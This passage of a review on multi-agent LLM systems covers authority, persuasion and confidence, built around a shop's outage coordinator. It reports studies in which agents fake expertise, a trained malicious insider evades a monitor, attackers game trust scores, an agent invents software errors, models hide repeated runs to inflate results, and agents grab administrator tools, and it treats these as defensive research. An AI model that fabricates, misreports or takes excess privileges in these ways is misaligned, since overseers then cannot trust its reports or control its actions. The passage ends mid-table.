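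The researchers varied the adversaries' apparent competence by changing the model that wrote their arguments. In one set of trials, the representative was Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, it scored 29.9% against three adversaries running on the same model and 22.6% against three running on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. As the representative, the 14B model scored 31.3% against 14B adversaries and 37.4% against 7B ones.

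Three adversaries are a majority of the five peers, so their number alone puts pressure on the representative. A single adversary, which is closer to the deployment agent's position, had much less effect. Replacing one 7B adversary with a 14B one lowered the small representative's MMLU-Pro score by about one point and left the larger representative's score almost unchanged. The largest such effect was on a test of choosing the right software tool, where the small representative's score fell from 73.8% to 67.6%.

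The adversaries' success depended on more than their ability. The 14B representative scored 35.1% on MMLU-Pro against three adversaries running on GPT-4o, a stronger model, and scored lower against three copies of its own model. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments persuade a model more when a related model wrote them. If so, a company that runs all its agents on one model makes its coordinator easier for those agents to mislead.

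To test the effect of length, the researchers had a single adversary expand its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. The effect depended on the question. BBQ tests social bias with questions about short scenes, half of which state the answer. In those scenes, the 14B representative's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 81.2% on questions about race and from 81.4% to 71.9% on questions about gender as the argument grew. In scenes that leave the answer open, where the correct response is that nobody can tell, its accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy fell by less than two points in every subject area.

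In one scene, a man at a crisis centre has just started getting counselling, and a woman there, an experienced therapist, "was able to help". The question is who provides counselling. Several peers answered correctly in one sentence each. The adversary argued in five sentences that the scene did not contain enough information, and the representative adopted that answer. A coordinator could make the same mistake if the database agent reports in one line that the orders table is intact and the deployment agent replies with three paragraphs on why such checks are inconclusive.

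These results do not separate length from content. The adversary's arguments grew from fewer than 60 words to about 250, so the longer ones may have contained more reasons as well as more padding. Padding the same argument with repetition would test whether length alone has any effect.

In the last set of trials, three adversaries at once presented themselves as credible, trustworthy experts with long experience, and the researchers compared them with three that made no special appeal. The 7B representative did no worse against the claimed experts, and sometimes did slightly better. The 14B representative lost accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject area. On BBQ, it lost up to 7 points when the scene left the answer open, and none when the scene stated the answer. The comparison probably understates the effect, because the standard instructions for adversaries already permitted "fake authority".

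The larger model thus abandoned facts stated in the text when given a long argument, and it yielded to appeals to credibility when the text did not settle the question. An anomaly is usually the second kind of case, since the coordinator would not need an expert if the logs plainly gave the cause. The sensible response is then often to report that the cause is still unknown, which is the kind of correct answer the model abandoned when it met appeals to credibility.

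The representative also had instructions to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so some of its apparent gullibility may be compliance with the task. A coordinator told to check each answer against the evidence first might do better, though the warning in the clinical pipeline is a reason not to assume this.

### Status

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, studied rank instead of knowledge. They gave pairs of agents jobs of unequal rank, such as principal and teacher or lab director and technician. Starting from the opening turns of an existing conversation, one agent tried to change the other's mind on an everyday topic. A separate model, GPT-5, judged whether the persuader had succeeded. Human annotators checked a sample of its verdicts and agreed with about 80% of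 them. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the persuader succeeded.

| Model | Lower-status persuader | Higher-status persuader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 1.6 |

Every model favoured the higher-status persuader, but larger models did so less. The difference was 6.1 points in Llama 8B and 1.6 in Llama 70B, 4.1 in Mistral 7B and 3.3 in Mistral 24B, and 1.8 in Qwen2.5 72B. Even the largest of these is small compared with the reversal in the clinical pipeline. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but being told that a particular colleague can be trusted on the matter at hand may influence a model more than a general difference in rank.

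Vijjini and colleagues also described the bias to the models and told them not to show it. This instruction made GPT-5 agents almost impossible to persuade. The success rate of higher-status persuaders fell from 18.2% to 1.8%, and that of lower-status persuaders from 15.7% to 1.6%, which narrowed the difference from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2. Higher-status persuaders still succeeded 1.13 times as often as lower-status ones, compared with 1.16 times before, though success rates this low make the ratio unreliable. The smaller open models changed much less, with Llama 3.1 8B's difference falling from 6.1 points to 4.9.

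A coordinator in that condition would be safe from a false claim by the deployment agent but would also ignore a true one. This amounts to having no allocation rule, since the rule's purpose is to bring in knowledge the coordinator lacks.

It is unclear from this design how much of the difference comes from the listener, because the models wrote the rest of the conversation in character after the opening turns, and a "principal" may have argued more firmly than a "teacher". The behavior of the titled agents in Choi and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect this. Rank is also a weak stand-in for expertise, as the carrier crews assume when they let decisions move down the hierarchy.

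### False credentials and early answers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested false credentials in a simulated market where AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented restaurants and contractors. Each business wrote its own description. In one condition, a restaurant falsely claimed honours including a place in the Michelin Guide and a James Beard Award nomination. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business.

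Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed virtually no response to false credentials or to any other manipulation in the study. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted false credentials, although Gemini was vulnerable to a strong form of prompt injection. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, shifted payments toward dishonest businesses, and credentials worked especially well on the two open models. Qwen3-14B completed too few purchases for its low figures to be evidence of resistance.

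The resistant models had an easier task than the coordinator does. A customer wanted particular dishes and amenities at a low price, and a Michelin listing was irrelevant to all of these, so an agent could ignore the credential without making a worse choice. A deployment agent's claim to understand the fault is directly relevant to the coordinator's decision, so the coordinator can be misled by it even while staying on task.

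The same study found that shopping agents on every model favored the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. GPT-4.1, choosing among contractors, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, which had been immune to false credentials, always took the first offer in some conditions. The customer loses nothing by this when the offers are equally good, so the figures do not show that the agents would have turned down a better later offer. They do suggest that an agent can gain a great deal by answering quickly, and an attacker who caused an outage can have a diagnosis ready before anyone else has checked the logs.

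This weakness may be easy to fix. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses together in search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among the three positions almost evenly. The advantage seems to come from arriving first, while position on the page matters little. A coordinator could therefore wait a fixed time for every agent's diagnosis and then read them together. In the checkout incident, waiting would have meant a few more minutes of lost sales.

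### How far the results carry over to newer models

Choi and colleagues' results come from GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and Ko and colleagues' figures on competence, length and credibility come mainly from two small Qwen models. Ko and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, o4-mini, as the representative, but only to see how many adversaries it could withstand. The newest models used as deciders in these experiments were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. A coordinator installed at the end of 2026 would probably run on a more capable model, so the percentages are a poor guide to how it would behave.

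It is also unclear whether more capable models are easier or harder to persuade with claims of expertise. Status influenced larger models less, and the stronger models in the marketplace ignored false credentials. But Qwen2.5 14B was more responsive than the 7B version to appeals to credibility, and to long arguments about facts it could read for itself. Perhaps more capable models learn to discount a bare title but also get better at following arguments, including bad ones. The danger would then shift from agents that announce their expertise to agents that write like experts. This is a guess, because the Qwen2.5 result compares only two small models.

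### When deference is correct

Most of these studies call deference a bias, which assumes that the decider should have ignored the cue. Huang and colleagues define excessive deference formally. They score each action by multiplying the probability that it is right on the evidence alone by a weight for the authority behind it. Deference is excessive if the weight changes which action scores highest and the authority's choice then turns out to be worse.

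In the shop, suppose the evidence gives the network agent's diagnosis a probability of 0.7 and the deployment agent's 0.3. Multiplying the odds of the deployment agent's diagnosis by any weight above 7/3, or about 2.3, reverses the choice. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the coordinator knows about the deployment agent. Suppose records show that this agent blames a release 80% of the time when a release is at fault and 20% of the time when it is not. If its opinion does not just repeat the evidence already counted, the correct weight is 80/20, or 4. The odds that a release is at fault then rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 0.63, and the coordinator should switch to the deployment agent's diagnosis.

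The coordinator would still be wrong in 37 of every 100 such cases. Each of these errors is excessive deference under the definition, even though the coordinator used the best rule available to it. An unsupported claim with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would not reverse the choice, but an accurate label can, and an agent that refuses to use accurate labels will make more mistakes.

However, a coordinator can make more correct decisions and still get a worse outcome. Suppose an attacker controls the specialist in 10 outages out of 100, and the specialist is right in 80% of the other 90. A coordinator that always follows the specialist is right 72 times, while one that decides alone is right, say, 60 times. Suppose also that a correct repair gains 10, an honest mistake loses 10 and an attack loses 200. Following the specialist then gains 720 and loses 2,180, for a net loss of 1,460. Deciding alone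 gains 600 and loses 400, for a net gain of 200. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a system that expects attacks should defer to a specialist.

### What a fair test holds fixed

In the clinical pipeline the senior clinician was wrong in every run, and in the marketplace the credentials in question were always false. A decider that ignored all claims of expertise would have scored perfectly on both. Ko and colleagues' adversaries also always argued for a wrong answer, although the honest peers beside them could help. Choi and colleagues chose questions that had no correct answer, because agents might otherwise agree by finding it. Their experiment can therefore show whether agents moved toward the opinion of an agent with a title, but not whether they were mistaken to do so.

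A fairer test would include cases where the expert is right and the other evidence points elsewhere. It would report how often a model follows an expert who is wrong and how often it rejects one who is right. Together, these error rates would show the trade-off in GPT-5's near-total refusal to be persuaded.

The expert's message should stay the same word for word while the label changes, as in Choi and colleagues' second experiment. Only the decider should see the label, since an agent that reads its own title may argue differently. The content, order and length of the other agents' messages should also stay fixed. The decider's instructions should neither ask it to follow its peers nor warn it against them.

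An experiment should keep the message the same and vary how reliable the title "expert" is. In one condition, the decider might see records showing that agents with this title are right nine times in ten. In another, the records might show that they are right half the time, and in a third, that agents choose their own titles. A good decider would often follow the message in the first condition and give the title no weight in the other two. A decider that defers equally in all three is responding to the word "expert", however accurate its decisions are on average.

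The shop's engineers could run a version of this on their own coordinator, using the agents' messages from past outages whose causes they now know. They could replay each outage with the agents' titles swapped, removed or left alone, keep the logs the same, and count how often the coordinator's decision changed.

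## How one persistent claimant can carry a whole group

A coordinator that doubts its own judgment of the deployment agent's diagnosis can ask the database, network and security agents whether they agree. If each agent is twice as likely to endorse a true diagnosis as a false one, one endorsement raises the probability that the diagnosis is true from 0.39 to 0.56, and three independent endorsements raise it to 0.84. If the second and third agents only repeat the first, the probability stays at 0.56, even though the coordinator receives the same three messages.

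Agents that share a channel usually fall in between. They read the claimant's message and then each other's replies to it. A claimant that never changes its answer can move them a little closer to that answer in every round.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Social scientists have used the Friedkin–Johnsen model since 1990 to describe how people's opinions change in discussion. An opinion in the model is a number, here an agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the latest release damaged the orders table. In each round, every agent takes a weighted average of the group's current opinions and then averages the result with the opinion it started with:

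next opinion = g × (group average) + (1 − g) × (starting opinion)

An agent with g = 0 never moves, and an agent with g = 1 has no attachment to its starting opinion.

Suppose the deployment agent stays at 1 whatever the others say. The other three start at 0, have a g of 0.8, and give equal weight to all four opinions, including their own. The group average starts at 0.25, so each of the three moves to 0.2. That raises the average to 0.4, so they move to 0.32, and then to 0.39 and 0.44. They settle at 0.5, where another round changes nothing, because 0.8 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.5.

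Nobody has examined the table in the meantime. The claimant's message moved each agent to 0.2, and the rest of the change came from agents averaging in opinions that the claimant had already shifted, which is called a persuasion cascade. An ideal reasoner would count the claimant's message once, however often it came back through other agents. A cascade also brings other agents to the claimant's side, and Ko and colleagues found that a deciding agent's accuracy fell as more peers argued for the wrong answer.

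If the three agents have a g of 1, they end up fully convinced, at 1. Giving the claimant less weight only delays this, unless the weight is zero. More generally, if each of the three gives the claimant a share w of its attention, they settle at gw / (1 − g(1 − w)).

| Other agents | g | Weight on the claimant (w) | Where the others settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
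| 7 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

### How well the model fits language models

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with real discussions among agents. Groups of four to eight agents answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds, while one agent defended a randomly chosen wrong answer. In every round, the agents stated a probability for each option. The researchers fitted the formula's weights to these probabilities afterwards; the agents did not use the formula themselves.

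Across six language models and two sets of questions, the fitted formula explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' opinions. When fitted only to the rounds through the seventh, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. This second test is probably easier than it sounds, because opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of little further change would often have been close. The fit also does not show how persuadable a new group will be, because the weights are estimated from a group's discussion.

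A better test of the model is whether it predicts which positions give an attacker the most influence, and it correctly ranks the three that Abedini and colleagues compared. They took questions that the honest agents all answered correctly without an attacker, and counted how many agents switched to a wrong answer when the attacker was present. In groups of six, the attacker converted 65% of the honest agents when all messages passed through it, 33% when everyone could talk to everyone, and 24% when it could reach the others only through a central agent.

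The shop's coordinator is such a central agent. If the specialists communicate only through it, each agent has a g of 0.8, and the coordinator weights the four specialists equally, then a deployment agent that never changes its position moves the coordinator to about 0.38 and the other three specialists to about 0.31. If the attacker controls the coordinator instead, the specialists settle at 0.8 because they hear from no other agent.

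### Three defences and their costs

Adding honest agents generally made the attacks less successful but required running more models. In the formula, however, extra agents help only if the claimant's share of attention shrinks. If seven agents each still gave the claimant a weight of 0.25, they would settle at 0.5, just as three do.

That may be why Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found in *When collaboration fails* that adding agents or rounds did not reliably help. In their debates, a single persuasive adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Retrieval, which lets a model look up documents to support its answer, could strengthen the attack by making flawed arguments seem more credible, even when the retrieval was poor. An agent that cites documents may keep a large share of the group's attention, however large the group is.

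A second defence is to make the honest agents more stubborn. If g is lowered from 0.8 to 0.5, the three agents settle at 0.2 instead of 0.5. But they would also settle at 0.2 if the deployment agent were right. A stubborn agent also has more influence over the others, whether or not it is competent. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes a group of three models with no attacker. One model, Grok-4.20, revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate, yet another model cited Grok's reasoning for 324 changes of verdict.

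The third defence is to give unreliable agents less weight. Abedini and colleagues had each agent answer ten warm-up questions whose answers the system's owner knew, and turned the results into trust scores. They instructed the honest agents to treat these scores as the main factor in their decisions. The table shows the percentage of initially correct agents that the attacker converted. In the last two columns, the attacker knew which questions were the warm-up and answered them correctly.

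| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, attacker games the warm-up | Scores also updated later, attacker games the warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

The agents were much easier to mislead when the attacker had earned a score dishonestly than when there were no scores. Praise in the agents' own instructions had a similar effect in the simulated clinic. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions repaired most of the damage, but three of the five models remained easier to mislead than without any scores. The updates also require an owner who knows the right answers to some of the questions under discussion, and the shop has no such answers during an outage.

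### What the group forgets, and what a skilled insider adds

The Friedkin–Johnsen model tracks opinions but not the facts behind them. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked both. The study split news articles into short factual statements, gave each agent some of them, and had agents running on GPT-4.1 discuss a yes-or-no question for three rounds. One malicious agent instead received a false story and argued for the opposite side. The honest agents together had enough facts to refute the story, and GPT-4.1 recognized every false story when it could read the whole article. Yet 58.9% of the final outputs contained the planted misinformation. Of the cases in which it appeared early, only 12.6% were free of it by the end. GPT-5 was told to count partial statements of the misinformation, so some of these outputs may have repeated only part of a story.

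The honest agents' messages retained 19.3% of the critical facts, meaning those whose omission could change a reader's judgment. Wan and colleagues compare this with 46.5% when no agent was malicious. But their main results give 46.5% for a separate set of ethical dilemmas. For news articles, which this test used, they give 32.2%, so the attacker may have caused a smaller drop than the comparison suggests.

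Much of the loss happens without an attacker. GPT-4.1 agents that revised their own answers three times in isolation lost 19% of the critical facts in the news articles, while agents in discussion lost 68%. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost 35% and 28% in discussion, so the misinformation test used the model that lost the most. In the shop, the database agent might mention in the first round that the damaged orders are older than the release. If no agent repeats this, the final summary the coordinator reads may omit the one fact that contradicts the diagnosis.

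Persistence is more dangerous when combined with skill. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, put one malicious insider into a debate with three honest agents on exam questions. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4% when the insider had been trained to persuade them, but only to 61.0% when the same small model defended the wrong answer without that training. The trained insider presented plausible derivations, sounded confident and sometimes claimed that the group had already agreed, which a coordinator can check by counting answers.

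The insider was also hard to find. A monitor that read the transcripts identified the insider in 13.0% of debates, and it wrongly flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider. Three defences that filter or discount messages brought accuracy back only to 32–46%. Retraining the honest agents to keep the answers they gave when no attacker was present restored it to 68.8% without lowering their accuracy in ordinary debates. Ju and colleagues did not train a new insider against the retrained agents, so it is unclear how long the protection would last.

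### Collecting answers before discussion

Agents that hear the claimant before giving their own answers may anchor on what it said. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends hiding the agents' answers from one another during the first response and varying the order in which they contribute. In the worked example, the coordinator would then have a record of three opinions of 0 and the deployment agent's 1. Discussion might still change the three agents' opinions, but the coordinator would know that they had changed.

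Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much independence discussion destroys. Three copies of the same model first answered separately. They then either read each other's responses or reconsidered the question alone for the same number of rounds. From the correlation ρ between the agents' errors, the researchers calculated how many independent voters the three were worth:

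effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three agents count as 3 voters if their errors are unrelated and as 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions that had initially divided the agents, three debaters counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had no contact with each other.

After three rounds, debate was only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than with solitary reconsideration. These results come from small open models, but *The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, likewise found that debate among copies of one model often did worse on hard benchmarks than a single model working alone.

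Asking the agents why they changed their answers may not reveal the copying. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of the cases where an agent ended up changing its answer, it already gave the new one at this point. The explanation it wrote afterwards could look like an independent check of the diagnosis without having been one.

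### When independent answers share an error

Preventing agents from communicating stops them from influencing each other, but their errors can still be correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The models never saw each other's answers, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent voters. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise this number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

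Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Models also share errors in a subject with less room for interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

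A coordinator that requires several votes before granting write access should therefore not assume the voters are independent when it calculates the risk. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the errors that 28 language models had in common to offer a way to choose the number of votes when a wrong approval and a wrong refusal do different amounts of harm.

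Agents running on different models can still all be misled if they read the same data, such as release notes in which an attacker has planted a diagnosis. Giving each agent different telemetry reduces that risk.

But agents with different data may be unable to answer alone. The network agent might know when the failures began, and the database agent might know which orders failed, but the cause becomes clear only when someone combines the two. A vote on the agents' first answers would miss it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such groups in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* and worked out when discussion can overturn a wrong majority.

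Their model has three rates. An agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. When it does so, it also adopts that answer in private with probability a. When it states its disagreement instead, reconsideration moves opinions toward the truth at a net rate γ. If nearly everyone is wrong, a small correct minority grows only if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that

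c < γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, discussion can rescue the group only if dissenters hide their view less than about 55% of the time.

In experiments with nine language models, the benefit of discussion shrank as c rose above this limit. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced c and increased the benefit. Switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning also increased the benefit, because reasoning models more often adopted the majority's answer in private. In contrast, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that telling models to think step by step cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. Until someone explains why these results differ, designers can't count on reasoning to protect a group.

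These results favour having the shop's agents give their first answers in private, then share observations before verdicts. The coordinator can then collect a second set of answers and compare it with the first. If all three agents have moved toward the deployment agent's answer and no new observation explains the change, the first set is the better evidence.

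## Overconfident agents that take authority without an attacker

Researchers instructed most of the agents described so far that persisted in their claims to defend a wrong answer. An agent that nobody has attacked can hold a wrong diagnosis just as firmly, because it overestimates how much it knows.

### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated agent gives diagnoses with a confidence of 0.8, 80% of them are correct. The table compares two imaginary agents that each gave 300 diagnoses.

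| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct (calibrated agent) | Correct (overconfident agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 60 |

The overconfident agent's accuracy is 15, 25 and 30 percentage points below its confidence. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of diagnoses in each row. It is 0.23 for the overconfident agent and 0 for the calibrated one.

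Calibration alone does not make an agent's confidence useful. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an agent that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence never distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The overconfident agent in the table is right more often when it states 0.9 than when it states 0.6, so its confidence does help distinguish them. A coordinator with the agent's record could read 0.9 as 0.6 and still use that information, but one without the record would accept the 0.9 as stated.

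### The selection effect

Suppose five specialist agents diagnose every outage, and the allocation rule gives decision authority to the most confident one. Four are calibrated. They always report confidence of 0.6, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.8 respectively, and each is right that often. The fifth always reports 0.99 and is right half the time. The rule chooses the fifth agent in every outage, so the system is right half the time. Without that agent, the rule would choose the one that is right 80% of the time.

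Following the most confident agent can also mislead a coordinator when no agent is overconfident on average. Suppose four agents are each right 70% of the time, and each independently states a confidence of 60% or 80% with equal probability. Their average confidence matches their accuracy, but in 15 cases out of 16 at least one of them states 80%. The coordinator will therefore nearly always expect 80% accuracy, although the agents it follows are right only 70% of the time.

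Voting can reduce the fifth agent's influence, depending on how the coordinator weights the votes. The next table assumes that each outage has two possible diagnoses and that the five agents' errors are independent.

| How the coordinator decides | Outages it gets right |
|---|---|
| Follow the most confident agent | 50% |
| Weight votes by the log-odds of stated confidence | 50% |
| Weight votes by stated confidence | 79% |
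| Count all votes equally | 79% |
| Weight votes by the log-odds of measured accuracy | 83% |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Weighting votes by log-odds is the best rule if the probabilities are accurate. The fifth agent's measured accuracy would give it a weight of 0, but if the coordinator uses stated confidence instead, that agent gets 4.6 and the other four together get 3.5, so it outvotes them even when they all disagree with it.

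### Stated confidence in debates and fault diagnosis

Language models tend to rate themselves likely to win an argument before it starts. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models and had each debater privately state its chance of winning after each of three speeches. Only one side can win, so the average should be 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones, and in 61.7% of debates both sides ended above 75%. When models debated identical copies of themselves, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the instructions said the chance was exactly 50%, the average started there but still rose to 57.1%.

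These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they estimated their chance of winning a debate, which differs from the chance of being right about a fault. The researchers also assigned the sides, so some of the confidence may have come from playing the part. Still, if a coordinator asks the network and deployment agents how sure they are only after they have argued, both may give higher numbers than they would have given before.

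Lin and colleagues tested four models on long tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averages over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. An agent investigating an outage is likely to ask for authority at that stage, after it has settled on a diagnosis.

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to diagnose faults in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. In an early version, the model rated its own confidence. The ratings were uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario, so the researchers replaced them with a label that a program computes from the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources consulted.

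ARGUS named the root cause of all ten faults the researchers injected, but reviewers found two of the diagnoses only partly correct in their details. Under the published rules, both receive the top label, "Very High", while the three diagnoses that receive the lower label, "High", were all fully correct. Ten cases are too few to dismiss the label. However, it measures whether the agent collected data, and an agent can collect all the data and still misread it. One engineer warned that a high label shown too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several engineers proposed that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, and that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports.

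An agent can also assert a correct diagnosis with too little evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 faults in two cloud applications. GPT-5 named the right root cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. A coordinator that recorded only whether diagnoses were right would count these cases as successes.

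When information is scarce, models may invent a cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a model that blamed failed file uploads on a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. Automatic scoring still rated the answer highly, partly because it described the symptoms in the same words as the correct answer. A coordinator could likewise overrate the deployment agent's answer if the agent describes the failed checkouts accurately but guesses at the cause.

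### Confidence-weighted voting

In the five-agent example, weighting votes by stated confidence was no better than counting them equally. Stan and Napoletano (2026) argue in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* that the confidence a group of models reports usually measures how decisively the group chose an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. In their tests with groups of three different models, a unanimous vote counted as complete confidence, yet unanimous groups were wrong 18% of the time. They then ignored stated confidence and weighted each model's vote by its reliability on questions with known answers, which improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points over an unweighted vote. About 25 such questions were enough to estimate the weights.

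People seem to gain more from confidence weighting than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With confidence-weighted voting, people's accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Part of that gain came from the debate itself, since single human judges also improved, from 41.3% to 57.6%. After the debate, highly confident human judgments were more reliable, which weighting depends on. No method of combining language-model judges significantly improved their accuracy.

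When all the judges in a panel ran on the same model, judges who started in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges who started in an incorrect minority adopted the right one. This happened even when the correct judges had reported greater confidence. The pattern reversed when the judges ran on different models. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) likewise warns that agents may ignore or misuse even calibrated confidence scores, and trains agents to both produce and use them.

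Confidence weighting has helped in some experiments. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, and weighting the answers by their confidence scores beat a simple majority. However, all 16 answers came from one model, so they shared whatever general overconfidence it had, and the weights only had to rank its better answers above its worse ones. The selection effect arises when a coordinator compares agents whose confidence is calibrated differently. How much weighting helps also depends on the model. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), two training methods produced nearly equal accuracy on single answers, but confidence-weighted voting helped one much more than the other.

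### What agents report when they are stuck

An agent that cannot do what its instructions demand may invent a reason for not doing it. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) begins with a banking agent running on GPT-4o. When a user threatened that its connection would "die", the agent produced three fake software errors with memory addresses, then returned to normal once the user changed the subject.

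In one set of experiments, an agent had to help a customer, but its workflow blocked the request. The researchers then removed honest responses, such as dropping the assigned role or citing a policy. They counted no fabrications in 360 turns while the main honest responses remained available. When more of these were removed, the agent fabricated in six of eight sessions of 60 turns each. It invented timeouts and software modules, and expanded fragments of error codes into full messages. A compliance agent under moderate pressure did not fabricate, because it could still truthfully use stock phrases such as "I am not authorised to comment".

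The researchers also supplied the correct billing figures partway through. The agent used them if it had not yet fabricated anything, but ignored them after two or more turns of fabrication. The researchers tested each of these conditions only once. The experiments used only GPT-4o, and the instructions at the higher pressure levels built on earlier ones that permitted plausible explanations and hinted at evasion, so the rate of six in eight is weak evidence about ordinary use. However, at one intermediate level the agent cited "audit restrictions" that appeared nowhere in its prompt, and the researchers did not count these as fabrications.

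The shop could create such a conflict by accident. If the coordinator demands a root cause within five minutes and the deployment agent cannot read the relevant table, the agent might report a database timeout that never occurred. The false report would look like telemetry and might make the request for write access seem more urgent. The coordinator could check it against the tool's own log.

Newer models can mislead without any such instructions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

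Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show they recognized this would inflate the scores. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol left them out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but researchers had to check every result either way. Picking the best of many noisy runs is the same selection effect within one agent's work. A deployment agent could similarly try a repair ten times on test data and report only the attempt that worked.

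### Administrative tools after a passing failure

A wrong diagnosis does more damage when the agent also takes wider access than the task requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had narrow permissions and three had broad ones, such as an administrator's power to override normal checks. Each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first call and worked on the second.

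The table shows the percentage of tasks in which an agent used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones. The overall rates combine the published figures for five types of risk. Infrastructure tasks, which include cloud services and system operations, are the most similar to the checkout incident.

| Model | All tasks | Infrastructure tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 64.3 |
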